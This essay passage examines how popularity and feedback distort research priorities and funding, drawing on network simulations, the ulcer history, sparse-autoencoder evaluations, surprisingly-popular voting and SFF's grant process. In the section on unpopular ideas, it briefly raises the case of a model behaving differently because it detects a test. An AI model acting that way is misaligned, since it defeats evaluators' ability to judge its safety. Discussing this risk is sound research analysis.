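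Popularity usually also reflects quality to some extent. The best songs rarely did badly even when visitors could see the download counts, and the astrophysicists who rushed to get their papers to the top of the list had good reason to expect citations. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* accepts that better researchers should receive more grants, but warns that feedback can exaggerate the real differences between them. A funder who ignored popularity would lose some information about quality, but treating popularity as a direct measure of merit would count the same early votes many times.

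### Telling deserved popularity from luck

A large lead doesn't show by itself whether a topic deserved it. The best additional evidence would come from groups that had not seen one another's choices. If two topics were equally good and each group followed the urn model, the same topic would lead in every group a quarter of the time with three groups, and once in 128 times with eight. Agreement among many such groups would make luck an unlikely explanation, although they could still share an error if they had all read the same papers.

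It also helps to find out how people first came across a topic, because a post that happened to be at the top of a page may have more votes because more people saw it. Comparing votes per reader would correct for this, but not for readers' tendency to vote in line with the displayed score. Hiding the score from a random half of readers would show how much it influences votes.

Sometimes a topic became popular early for a good reason that no longer applies, as with genes that were once easier to study than others. A funder could ask which tools or circumstances first made a topic attractive and whether other topics now have them too. Evidence collected without regard to popularity, such as a test applied to every item on a list, would show whether the most popular ones still stand out.

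The number of independent attempts to test a claim, including those that failed to confirm it, is more useful for judging research findings than the number of papers on the subject. Confirmation by twenty separate teams is good evidence for a result, but a set of twenty papers reporting different results about a fashionable subject may include several false positives. Counting those papers as support for the subject would favor it because many people already work on it.

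## Popularity where research results are hard to verify

Good results can draw people to an unpopular method, but only if someone is still using it. If everyone abandons the better of two methods, nobody produces the evidence that would bring them back.

### Two methods and noisy results

The philosopher Kevin Zollman has used computer simulations to study how a group of honest, careful scientists might make this mistake. Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, used a model by the economists Bala and Goyal that works as follows:

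1. Method A works 50% of the time, and everyone knows it. Method B works 50.1% of the time, but the scientists know only that the figure is either 50.1% or 49.9%.
2. Each scientist starts with a random degree of confidence that B is better, and uses whichever method seems better.
3. In every round, each scientist tries the chosen method 1,000 times. They then revise their confidence with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, using their own results and those of the colleagues they communicate with.
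4. The simulation ends when everyone has chosen A or everyone is nearly certain that B is better.

B often looks like the worse method, because the difference is so small. In about 46% of rounds, a scientist using B gets fewer than 500 successes. One such round usually changes little, but the effect grows when scientists pool their results. Suppose ten scientists are all using B, and one of them is 60% confident that it is better. The chance that a single round makes this scientist switch to A depends on whose results they see:

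| Results the scientist sees | Trials | Chance of switching |
|---|---|---|
| Their own | 1,000 | 0.06% |
| Their own and two colleagues' | 3,000 | 2.5% |
| All ten scientists' | 10,000 | 11% |

If everyone sees all the results, a round this bad makes everyone who was at most 60% confident in B switch to A at once. If the scientists form a ring and each hears only from the two beside them, some will probably miss the worst results and keep using B. Their later results may win the others back. Overrating B tends to correct itself, because scientists who overrate it keep using it and find out how well it works. Those who switch to A learn nothing more about B from their own work.

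Zollman found that rings were slower to agree than fully connected groups but more likely to agree on the better method. Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, showed that stubbornness can have the same benefit as limited communication. When scientists started with very strong opinions, one round of bad results could not sway them all, and fully connected groups became the most reliable. But stubborn scientists who also communicated little often failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds. Groups did best when disagreement lasted long enough for them to test both methods and then ended.

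### How narrow the conditions are

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O’Connor, 2017) reran the simulations under a wider range of conditions and found that the ring usually had no advantage. In groups of ten, its lead was less than 2% when B worked 51% of the time, and it disappeared once B worked at least 52.5% of the time. The lead also shrank when groups were larger or when each scientist ran more trials per round. With 100 scientists and B at 50.1%, fully connected groups settled on the better method in 99.12% of runs and rings in 100%, but the rings took an average of 1,977 rounds and the fully connected groups took 20.

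Limited communication therefore helps only when a field has few researchers, little data and two methods of nearly equal quality. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues think there are better remedies than withholding data from researchers who already have too little. Some researchers could keep testing the method that looks less promising, or the field could require a minimum amount of evidence before accepting or rejecting a theory.

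Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, accepts that diversity matters mainly for difficult problems. This fits several experiments in which groups of people searching for a good solution sometimes did better when they saw less of one another's work. Zollman adds that measures to preserve diversity delay agreement and can split a community into hostile camps. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* raises the same concern about fields that are slow to take up a successful theory.

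Parts of AI safety seem to meet the conditions. The *Shallow review* estimated that only 10 to 15 people were building tools for multi-agent safety. One small experiment may also not show which of two methods is slightly better. But the model assumes that every scientist wants to find the truth. Rosenstock and colleagues cite other simulations in which some members try to persuade the rest of their own view, and well-connected groups did better in those. A company promoting its own safety method could influence researchers in a similar way.

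The model also assumes that everyone can tell a success from a failure. If researchers count the wrong thing as success, more data will make them more confident in a mistake, even if they share the data widely.

### What ended a mistake about ulcers

Zollman illustrated the model with the history of stomach ulcers. In 1954, the prominent specialist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in biopsies from more than 1,000 people, but he had used a stain that shows the relevant bacteria poorly. In Zollman's account, this study led doctors to abandon the correct theory that bacteria cause ulcers.

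In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) checked this account by searching 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from the decade before Palmer's study. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, while 145 contained the word "acid" or a related term. Most researchers publishing in English had apparently already lost interest in bacteria. Radomski and colleagues doubt that anyone will easily find another case of a field abandoning the better theory because a misleading result spread too widely. They point out that the more people read a flawed study, the more likely someone is to notice the flaw.

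Doctors eventually changed their minds because of what happened to patients. By 1978, they knew that acid-reducing drugs relieved ulcers without curing them. Zollman recounts that Barry Marshall, who with Robin Warren had linked ulcers to a bacterium, drank a solution containing it, fell ill and recovered with antibiotics. Other scientists then replicated the pair's studies. The correction took decades, even though doctors could observe and treat the disease. People trying to prevent a disaster from future AI systems have no such cases to observe or treat, so a mistaken consensus could be even harder to correct.

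### The median researcher problem

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who writes on LessWrong, argues that roughly average researchers decide which ideas spread through a field, because there are so many of them. He calls this the median researcher problem. If most people in a field misunderstand statistics, for example, its best researchers will recognise a badly analysed study, but most of their colleagues will repeat its findings. A small community of unusually able people could therefore do better than the whole field by spreading better ideas.

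As evidence, Wentworth cites a large gap in average IQ between students in fields whose findings often fail to replicate and students in fields whose findings replicate. Commenters thought this weak evidence because the fields also differ in what they study. Human behaviour is hard to measure, which could make findings in psychology less reliable no matter who did the research.

Others replied that influence is far less equal than Wentworth assumes. Every vote in an election counts the same, so the middle voter can decide the result, but the head of a laboratory can forbid bad practices regardless of what its average member thinks. A small share of researchers probably also publish most of the prominent papers and train many of the next generation. If so, Wentworth's argument applies better to forum votes and open polls than to decisions about which projects a laboratory pursues.

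Leaders may still go along with bad practices, since they need grants and publications to support their staff. One commenter recalled a researcher admitting, before the replication failures became a scandal, that their work, like most of the field's, rested on shaky foundations. The researcher saw no way to change this. Better training in statistics would do little for someone who already understands the problem but can't act on it without risking grants and publications.

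A more promising explanation is that success is easier to see in some fields than in others. An average engineer can see whether a colleague's aircraft flies, and will copy the designs that work. An average physicist can trust relativity partly because satellite navigation depends on it. In fields where recognising good work takes the same skill as doing it, average researchers have little except reputation and popularity to judge it by.

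Demand for answers can make this worse. One commenter compared nutrition with planetary science. Data is scarce in both fields, but few people are waiting for answers from planetary science, while the public wants to know what to eat even if researchers can't tell them. AI safety is closer to nutrition in this respect, because companies and governments want to know now whether their systems are safe.

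### Easy problems and hard ones

Wentworth made a related argument in *The Field of AI Alignment*, a 2024 LessWrong post. The post compares most safety researchers to the drunk man in an old joke, who loses his keys in a park but searches under a streetlight because he can see better there. Wentworth thinks researchers have favoured problems they can make progress on over the real obstacles to human survival.

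The post explains this with two imaginary newcomers. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when nobody can check. After a few months, she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to another subject. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge the truth. He soon has small results, so he continues and funders keep supporting him. If this happens often enough, most of the field will be working on problems like Bob's. Cumulative advantage can then widen the gap, because newcomers will find more colleagues and mentors working on those problems.

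This can happen without anyone judging how important the two problems are. Wentworth accepts that the easier problems could be the right ones, but the process would favour them either way.

Wentworth also thinks many people avoid a hard problem as soon as they see no way to begin, then find reasons to work on something easier. He attributes this partly to recruitment through university effective altruism clubs. He proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical skills of a physics postdoc and letting them form a mostly separate community.

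One critic replied that Wentworth was describing sensible attention to tractability. Researchers have to turn a statement like "nobody knows what is going on inside these models" into a defined task, such as making a model behave as if it had never seen certain data, before they can work on it. Solving a simplified version of a problem first is a standard technique in mathematics and engineering, provided someone returns to the harder version later.

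The critic thought that persisting with a failed approach had probably done as much damage as choosing easy problems. The critic guessed that decision theory once took up about 30% of alignment researchers' time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had worked on it partly because it was the easiest problem to hire people for. Abstract subjects, too, can become popular because they are convenient. The critic doubted that recruiting physicists would help, since many people with physics doctorates were already in the field and faced the same incentives as everyone else.

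Researchers doing abstract work may also get no sign of whether it is useful. Another commenter feared that theorists would produce elegant mathematics with no connection to real AI systems. A third defended Wentworth's own theory that different minds tend to form similar concepts, citing an experiment on current models that seemed to support it. The sceptic replied that the theory would matter only if advanced systems relied on those concepts enough for people to control the systems, and thought this very unlikely.

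Both sides could agree to judge a solution to an easy version of a problem by whether it still works when the problem gets harder. Wentworth judges practical safety research by whether it will remain relevant once other parts of the problem change. Researchers can partly check this by trying a method on a more capable model, but they cannot yet try it on the systems that worry Wentworth most.

LessWrong's annual review did not settle the dispute. One user voted −4 on the post and guessed that it had received 328 karma because it was so provocative. Another voted +4 and praised its account of how people avoid hard problems. Both had about a year to reconsider, but during that time no result appeared that could prove either of them wrong.

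### Unpopular ideas that worked

Leo Gao, an AI researcher, answered Wentworth with an example from the development of AI. Many academics disliked GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Almost nobody noticed the paper on scaling laws, which showed that language models improve predictably as they get larger and train on more data. According to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, most commentators also found the 2020 GPT-3 paper disappointing. Sceptics said for years that such models only appeared to understand language. Gao thought that people who dismiss all practical safety work as superficial might be making the same mistake.

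Wentworth accepted that most work in any field is poor, but objected that in alignment the poor work is also the most popular. Gao replied that in AI research, too, the most popular ideas were for a long time not the ones that worked, yet the field had made progress.

The field recovered because larger models wrote visibly better text, and eventually anyone could try one. A safety method may never produce such clear evidence. If a model behaves well after researchers apply the method, the method may have worked, the model may never have been dangerous, or the model may have behaved differently because it detected the test. Scaling's success is also no reason to favour unpopular ideas, since people have forgotten most of the ones that failed.

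Researchers may not even agree on what counts as success. *What just happened?*, a critique of the field's turn towards practical and experimental work, argues that no widely accepted definition of "alignment research" now picks out work that is robustly good for the world. Without an agreed aim, researchers can disagree about whether a result is a breakthrough or a distraction.

### Sparse autoencoders as a test case

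Interpretability is a good area in which to examine these arguments because even Wentworth, who thought it might solve the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seemed to have, exempted it from the worst of the criticism. Gao thought it could either succeed the way scaling had or prove to be a dead end. Within interpretability, sparse autoencoders became popular before anyone had shown that they were better than simpler tools.

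A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations. People can't easily read these lists, because one number may play a part in representing many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few "features" from a large collection. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a language or a harmful request. They train the autoencoder to minimise

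loss = reconstruction error + λ × total activity of the features

The first term penalises the autoencoder for losing information. The second penalises it for using too many features at once, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Researchers can easily measure the loss and see it fall as they improve their designs. But a low loss does not show that the features match the concepts the model uses, or that they help anyone make the model safer.

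By early 2025, sparse autoencoders had been the "hot topic" of mechanistic interpretability for a year and a half, according to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*. Google DeepMind's team had made scaling them to larger models one of its two main goals, and it released a large collection of the autoencoders in August 2024. Yet few studies had rigorously compared them with standard methods, and most reported measures such as reconstruction error.

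Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made such comparisons for probing in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* In probing, researchers train a simple classifier to detect something about a text from a model's activations. Sparse autoencoders at first seemed to help with finding misleading patterns and low-quality data, but simple methods gave similar results. The team had wanted the autoencoders to do better, and in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* they describe being "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared whenever they found a strong enough alternative.

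Some earlier successes also look less impressive when compared with a simple alternative. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* describes several promising results, but each came from a detailed study of one example, and the comparisons varied in rigour. In one study, researchers used features to remove bias from a classifier, but others later found that deleting gendered words also did well on that task.

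In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests. They expected a classifier using a few readable features from sparse autoencoders to be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in its training examples. They tested this on new kinds of jailbreak, which are requests worded to get around a model's safety training. Linear probes, which give each activation a weight and add up the results, performed nearly perfectly, and the sparse autoencoders did worse. Because of this and parallel work, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders lower priority "for the moment".

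Sparse autoencoders may still be useful despite these results. A linear probe needs labelled examples of what it should detect, so researchers must already know what they are looking for. A sparse autoencoder doesn't need labels, so it might reveal something nobody had thought to check. One researcher had success with the tool in a game where teams searched for a hidden flaw planted in a model, but searching texts by meaning proved a good alternative there too. The researcher concluded that the success was less impressive than it had seemed, and that interpretability as a whole was a less important research direction.

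*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* was more encouraging. It described further work as reasonable for anyone with a promising idea who did not assume that the current tools already worked well. A future version of these tools might be more useful for understanding and controlling AI systems. In Zollman's model, people who continue with an apparently inferior method provide the only evidence that could show the majority was wrong to abandon it.

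### Where sparse autoencoders stand in 2026

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) later gave more reason for doubt. It tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features the researchers knew. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore do well on the measure that made the tool look successful while missing most of what researchers want it to find.

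*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examines the tests used to evaluate sparse autoencoders. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an autoencoder trained on a tenth of the usual data scored 0.797 on a test of how well single features identify concepts, compared with 0.805 for one trained on all of it. Such scores may reveal little, because autoencoders that perform similarly do not necessarily contain the same features. A researcher who retrained the autoencoder could therefore reach a different explanation of the same model.

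Other researchers are trying to improve the tool or learn more from it. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) diagnoses and tries to repair reliability problems in one common design. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) studies how features affect a model's later processing. Research on the tool continues, but much of it now concerns whether the tool can be trusted.

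Google DeepMind's team tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task, published the disappointing result and gave it as a reason for changing direction. If the tool had been only a fad, researchers might have moved on to something newer without learning whether it worked. People who had helped develop it also helped correct the field's view of it. Rajamanoharan led the development of two improved designs in 2024, then worked on both of the critical studies from 2025. This supports the view that a few leading researchers can change a field's direction without waiting for the average researcher to agree.

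Because the teams overlapped, the two critical studies were also not fully independent. Neel Nanda was among those who worked on both. If the rest of the field had abandoned sparse autoencoders solely because of these studies, it would have relied heavily on a few people's choice of tasks. The 2026 test on artificial data is useful partly because a different team approached the question differently.

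The field could have corrected itself sooner, because linear probes take little compute and researchers could have compared them with sparse autoencoders before so many people took up the newer tool. The year and a half of enthusiasm therefore looks partly like a fad. Researchers were able to correct it because they could label requests as harmful or harmless and count each method's mistakes. They have no equally simple test for whether an AI supervisor will remain trustworthy when it oversees a much more capable system, so a popular but mistaken approach to that problem could last longer.

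### Six researchers and nine grants

Funders face the same difficulty when they look back at their own choices. *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* describes how Nuño Sempere of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute asked six researchers in 2022 to value nine of those grants. Sempere chose friends and colleagues who knew something about AI safety and whose judgement seemed good. They estimated how much more good each grant had done than the others, counting only what would not have happened without it.

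Most participants first used two methods:

- **Comparing pairs.** They said how many times more valuable one grant was than another, and a program turned the answers into a value for each grant.
- **Building a tree.** They compared each grant with a reference grant of the same kind. They then compared the reference grants with a year of work by Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher.

Participants gave each estimate as a range they were 90% confident contained the right value. Often a participant's two ranges for the same grant did not overlap, as if someone had answered "10 to 100" by one method and "500 to 1,000" by the other. At least one of those ranges must be wrong, so the experiment exposed errors even though nobody knew the grants' true value.

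About a month later, the group discussed the grants for an hour, though one of the six participants only read the notes. They then made new estimates, which largely agreed this time. For a grant to Oxford University for research on the global politics of AI, all six ranges overlapped.

Overlap is a lenient standard, however. One person's range for the Oxford grant ran from 0.1 to 1,000, so it would have overlapped with almost any other answer. Another ran from −16 to 54, which allowed for the grant having done harm, and a third ran from 48 to 90. The last two ranges overlapped only between 48 and 54.

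Sempere considered the agreement a weak sign of accuracy. The participants may have learned from one another, sensibly deferred to whoever knew most about each grant, or given in to social pressure. All of them had also received a briefing that included some of Sempere's own opinions, which could have moved their estimates in the same direction before anyone spoke.

The strength of agreement as evidence depends on how people reached it. Suppose six people each say which of two grants did more good, and each has a 60% chance of being right. If they decide independently, all six will choose the right grant 4.7% of the time and the wrong one 0.4% of the time, so a unanimous choice has about a 92% chance of being right.

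Suppose a group is equally likely to start out favouring the right grant or the wrong one, and then discusses the choice. If discussion produces unanimity in 90% of the groups that favoured the right grant and 80% of those that favoured the wrong one, a unanimous group has only a 53% chance of being right. Agreement is weak evidence here because the group would probably have agreed even if it had favoured the wrong grant. People who never meet can also agree because they share the same errors.

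Sempere suggested asking a separate group, or another person with good judgement, to value the grants independently. For more important decisions, Sempere preferred to write out the steps by which a grant might do good. In an example about GovAI, the research group behind the Oxford grant, Sempere assumed a 12% chance that someone would build AGI before 2030, a 30% chance that it would be built in Britain, and a 90% chance that DeepMind would then be the builder. Sempere also assumed that GovAI's work would raise the chance of a good outcome in that case from 50% to 55%. Multiplying the three probabilities by this five-point increase gives a 0.16% reduction in existential risk. Sempere published 0.081%, apparently after also multiplying by the initial 50%. When Sempere replaced the single figures with ranges, the estimate rose to 0.52%.

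A reader can find that slip because each step is visible, which would not be the case for a total agreed in discussion. But correcting the arithmetic does not show whether GovAI improved the odds by five percentage points. Sempere had guessed that figure largely because GovAI's founder had taken a senior post at DeepMind, and he thought a better estimate could be anywhere from less than half a point to more than five.

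## Methods meant to improve crowd rankings

Organisers can change how people produce a ranking even when nobody can check it against results. In *Comparing three approaches for involving patients in research prioritization* (2020), Lavallee, Lawrence and colleagues assigned older Americans with back pain to an online vote, a focus group or a two-round Delphi survey. The focus groups and the Delphi survey agreed on four of their top five research topics, but the online vote and the Delphi survey agreed on only two. Part of the difference may be chance, since the vote and the focus groups each had fewer than 40 people. The study also could not show which list was best.

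Other methods try to correct a particular fault in ordinary voting, such as a majority that is wrong or a score that ignores how much money a project already has.

### Asking people to predict the vote

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposed a way to find the right answer when most voters are wrong. Each person chooses an answer and also predicts what share of the others will choose each one. The winner is the "surprisingly popular" answer, which gets more votes than people predicted.

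Suppose a funder asks 100 researchers whether the next grant would do more good on problem A or problem B. A gets 60% of the votes, but the researchers predicted 75% on average. B gets 40%, more than the predicted 25%, so B wins.

This makes sense if the researchers know roughly how the vote would go in each case. Say they believe A would get 85% if it were the better problem, and 60% on reputation alone if B were better. They don't know which is true, so they predict a figure in between. The actual vote of 60% is what they would expect if B were better.

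Prelec and colleagues illustrate the rule with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. People who know the capital is Harrisburg expect many others to get it wrong. Both groups therefore predict a high "yes" vote, and the actual "yes" vote is lower than they predict. Giving more weight to confident voters would not have helped, because the two groups were about equally confident.

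The rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, artwork prices, and skin lesions, which dermatologists diagnosed. Errors fell by 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where people usually predicted a fairly even split, so the rule could rarely overturn the majority.

The art prices are the closest parallel to neglected research. For a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but a majority did so only 10% of the time. Each professional reasonably assumed that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted that shared assumption once per person. The surprisingly popular rule needed only about a quarter of the votes to accept a high price. AI safety researchers may likewise all sensibly assume that obscure ideas rarely work. A majority vote would then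 reject an obscure idea even if a quarter of them had seen good evidence for it.

### Future events and longer lists

A choice between research problems is partly a prediction, and the rule has done less well with predictions. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, compared it with majority votes on sports and elections:

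| Judges | Events | Majority vote correct | Surprisingly popular rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 216 American football games | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| Students with the best quiz scores | The same games | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| All online workers | 110 election races | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| Workers who called themselves extremely knowledgeable | The same races | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| Workers with the best quiz scores | The same races | 79.6% | 82.7% |
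| Mostly basketball fans | 465 basketball games | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The rule helped slightly when the judges had shown their knowledge in a quiz, but not when they had only claimed it. Even the largest gain was three or four election races, and a statistical forecasting site beat the rule in all three studies. Surveys of AI safety specialists usually let people decide which subjects they know well enough to rate, so their respondents are closer to the judges who had only claimed knowledge, the group that did worst.

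The rule is also hard to extend from two options to a long list. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) explains that the original method would require a prediction for every possible order. Five problems can be ordered in 120 ways, and ten in more than 3.6 million.

*SP-Rank* (Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan, 2026) tested a simpler version on 1,152 online workers. Participants saw four or five items at a time, such as countries to rank by population, and in the fullest version they also predicted the most common order among participants. The researchers then combined these short lists into rankings of 36 or 50 items. In the 50-item rankings, adding predictions raised one standard voting rule's score from 0.13 to 0.54 and another's from 0.40 to 0.62, where 1 means perfect agreement with the true order and 0 means no relation.

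Those are large improvements, but neighbouring items in each short list were six places apart in the true order, so participants never had to separate near-ties like those at the top of the ranking in the Delphi study on AI risks. The questions also had established answers, which some participants could already have known.

### Would the rule work for research priorities?

People can guess how many others know the capital of Pennsylvania because they have a lifetime's experience of what others know. Nobody has similar experience of how researchers vote when an obscure problem is the best one, because nobody finds out afterwards which problem was best. A gap between votes and predictions may therefore show only that one group is less visible. If 10% of researchers support a proposal and people predict 3% because its supporters rarely post on forums, funders following the rule would fund it.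 They would also fund a proposal based on a misunderstanding if its supporters posted just as rarely.

An AE Studio survey gives some idea of how well alignment researchers know one another's views. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, asked roughly 125 researchers, mostly recruited through LessWrong, what they believed and what they thought the community believed. The researchers were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability and least enthusiastic about theoretical work, and they predicted this order accurately.

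The surprisingly popular rule relies on the gap between actual and predicted votes, so it provides little information when predictions are that accurate. Suppose 70% of 125 respondents call interpretability promising and the average prediction is 69%. Sampling error could easily move the first figure by four points, so the one-point gap could easily be due to chance. Researchers may have learned from years of forum votes and published surveys what their colleagues prefer, but not whether those preferences are right.

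The respondents misjudged the community on other subjects. Most did not expect AGI within five years but thought their colleagues did. They also wrongly predicted that others would see safety research and work on AI capabilities as incompatible. On both questions, the surprisingly popular answer would probably have been the majority's answer anyway. The mistaken predictions could come from hidden knowledge, or from people with alarming views writing more often.

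Berg and colleagues also found that most respondents doubted that current research covered the range of plausible approaches. A crowd can therefore suspect that its list is missing something without being able to name it. Counting the votes differently would not add the missing items. AE Studio has an interest in this finding because it specialises in neglected approaches, but it published the anonymised data for others to check.

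People could manipulate the rule too. A researcher who wants B to win can predict an absurdly low vote for B, which makes its actual vote look more surprising. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with the "Bayesian truth serum", a scoring system that rewards accurate predictions and gives each answer a score of

log(actual share of votes ÷ predicted share)

In the example above, choosing B would score log(40 ÷ 25), or +0.47, and choosing A would score log(60 ÷ 75), or −0.22. In theory, people maximise their expected score by answering honestly. But a small bonus would do little to deter dishonesty in someone whose laboratory stood to gain a million-dollar grant.

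Even with honest voters, the rule finds only the answer best supported by the evidence they have. It can help when a minority knows something the majority doesn't, but there is no such minority if all the researchers have relied on the same misleading papers.

### Asking what the next dollar would do

A ranking shows which project people like most, but not when it has enough money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which advises the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn on grants, asks its evaluators about this directly. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a round in which twelve evaluators, called recommenders, gave each application a marginal utility function, a curve showing how much good each further dollar would do.

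Suppose a recommender has $300,000 to divide and values two projects as follows:

| Grant | Value if spent on A | Value if spent on B |
|---|---|---|
| First $100,000 | 10 | 7 |
| Second $100,000 | 6 | 5 |
| Third $100,000 | 2 | 3 |

Giving everything to the top-ranked project, A, would produce a total value of 18. Spending each $100,000 where it does the most good would give A $200,000 and B $100,000, for a total value of 23.

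In the 2021 round, recommenders drew each curve by choosing the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the shape in between. Software then cycled through the recommenders, and on each turn it spent $1,000 on whatever that recommender valued most. If someone else had already given A its first $100,000, the next recommender's money would start at 6 on A's curve instead of 10. The procedure therefore accounts for how much funding a project already has, which most votes leave out. Tallinn uses similar curves to decide how much to rely on each recommender.

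Funders can also use the curves after the round. In *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round*, SFF used them to simulate where another $5 million would go. A funder with only a ranked list would have to guess whether to give more to the winners or fund applicants further down the list.

But the curves can reward organisations for exaggerating how much they need. Suppose the marginal value of money falls in a straight line from 10 at the first dollar to zero at the amount requested. It reaches 5 after $500,000 for an applicant who asks for $1 million, but after only $100,000 for one who asks for $200,000. A recommender can correct for this by changing the curve, but only if they have enough time to investigate how much the applicant could really spend.

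In *SFF is very suboptimal*, a former recommender praises the basic idea but calls the implementation bad. Recommenders had one hour to look at the top of about 150 to 200 applications and score their interest in each, or 18 to 24 seconds per application. A neglected problem that takes five minutes to explain could easily be dropped at this stage, before anyone drew a careful curve for it.

The method matters most when good projects compete for limited money. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) recalls that as a recommender in 2021 he struggled to find worthy applications, so it was often enough to decide whether a project was better than nothing. In 2025 he saw more good applications than the fund could support, and recommenders needed the curves to decide which good project should lose its last $100,000.

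SFF's announcement lists where the $34.33 million went but doesn't cover what it achieved, so it can't show whether the grants were better than those a simple vote would have chosen. Other funders are nevertheless adopting the approach. Developers are building *Lightcone Commons*, a new funding platform, on software that has already helped distribute more than $100 million.

### Betting on results

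Prediction markets are meant to reduce the influence of popularity by making people lose money when they are wrong. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents suggests a probability of about 60%. If a fashionable claim trades at 90 cents and someone has good reason to think it false, they can profit by betting against it. A well-informed minority can therefore move the price if its members have enough money and can wait for the result.

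A prediction market on "Which approach will solve alignment?" would have trouble producing that result. Traders would need an agreed way to tell whether alignment had been solved, and a model that behaved well in every test might still behave badly later. The organisers could ask a panel to decide in 20 years, but traders would then be predicting the panel's opinion, including its prejudices.

The wait would also distort the price. Suppose traders think a method has a 60% chance of success and could earn 5% a year elsewhere. A contract that pays $1 in 20 years if the method succeeds is worth only about 23 cents to them today. The market could fix this by paying interest on the money it holds, but interest wouldn't help if failure meant a catastrophe that killed everyone. Traders who bet on failure could never spend their winnings, and those who bet on success would lose only money they couldn't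 have spent anyway. The price could therefore rise close to $1 even if traders thought failure quite likely.

When a funder uses a market to choose projects, there is also no way to learn whether the estimates for rejected projects were right. Suppose traders estimate how well each of ten projects would do if funded, and the funder supports the top three. A trader could push down the price of a rival's project at no cost, because bets on the seven unfunded projects never pay out. The funder could reduce this risk by funding a few low-priced projects at random and settling those bets as well.

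Prediction markets work better for experiments that will soon have a clear result. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola et al., 2026) asked people to forecast whether classic psychology findings would replicate. In AI safety, a market in 2024 could have asked whether sparse autoencoders would beat linear probes at detecting harmful requests. Google DeepMind's comparison the following year would have settled the question. A low price on the autoencoders might also have encouraged someone to run the comparison sooner.

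Such a forecast covers only one step in the case for a research area. Suppose a method has a 70% chance of working on today's models and, if it does, a 20% chance of working on much more capable ones. The chance of both is 14%. Traders can soon learn whether the 70% was reasonable, but the 20% may stay untested for years. The bet also doesn't measure how much good success would do.

A funder can still use past forecasts to choose judges. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) compares markets with polls that ask people directly for forecasts. The two were equally good for identifying the best forecasters, and the study recommends small, select crowds. An AI safety funder could therefore run a simple poll on upcoming experiments instead of building a market, then give more weight to those who did well. Their skill would be most relevant to judging tractability, since correctly predicting thirty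 experiments is weak evidence of good judgement about which disasters are most likely.

### Giving unpopular judgements a chance

Ranking projects by average score tends to favour those that everyone quite likes over those that a few people think are excellent. If ten judges all give project A 6 out of 10, its average is 6. If one judge gives project B 10 and the other nine give it 4, its average is 4.6, so it ranks below A. A funder could instead let each judge control part of the budget, so the one enthusiast could fund B.

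SFF's procedure mostly works this way, but it also includes a simulated recommender that averages everyone's curves. The recommendations from the three tracks of the 2025 round can be compared with those of this average:

| Organisation | Main track | Freedom track | Fairness track | Simulated average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 |
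| SecureDNA | $1,423,000 | $77,000 | $0 | $0 |
| FAR AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 |
| GovAI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 |

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute got almost all its support from the Freedom track and nothing from the average, while FAR AI got most of its support from the average. Each dollar from one recommender lowers the value of the next dollar, so the institute may have got nothing from the average because the Freedom track had already given it enough. The figures therefore don't prove that the average recommender disliked the institute. Most of the institute's total was also a promise to match other people's donations.

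Ranking each project by the highest score any judge gives it is unreliable, because very high scores are often mistakes. Suppose each judge's score has a typical random error of 10 points out of 100. The highest of ten scores for the same project will be about 15 points too high on average, and the highest of fifty about 22 points too high. Adding judges therefore makes the highest score less accurate, even though it makes the average more accurate. Giving each judge a limited budget helps, because a judge who backs one project has to give up others.

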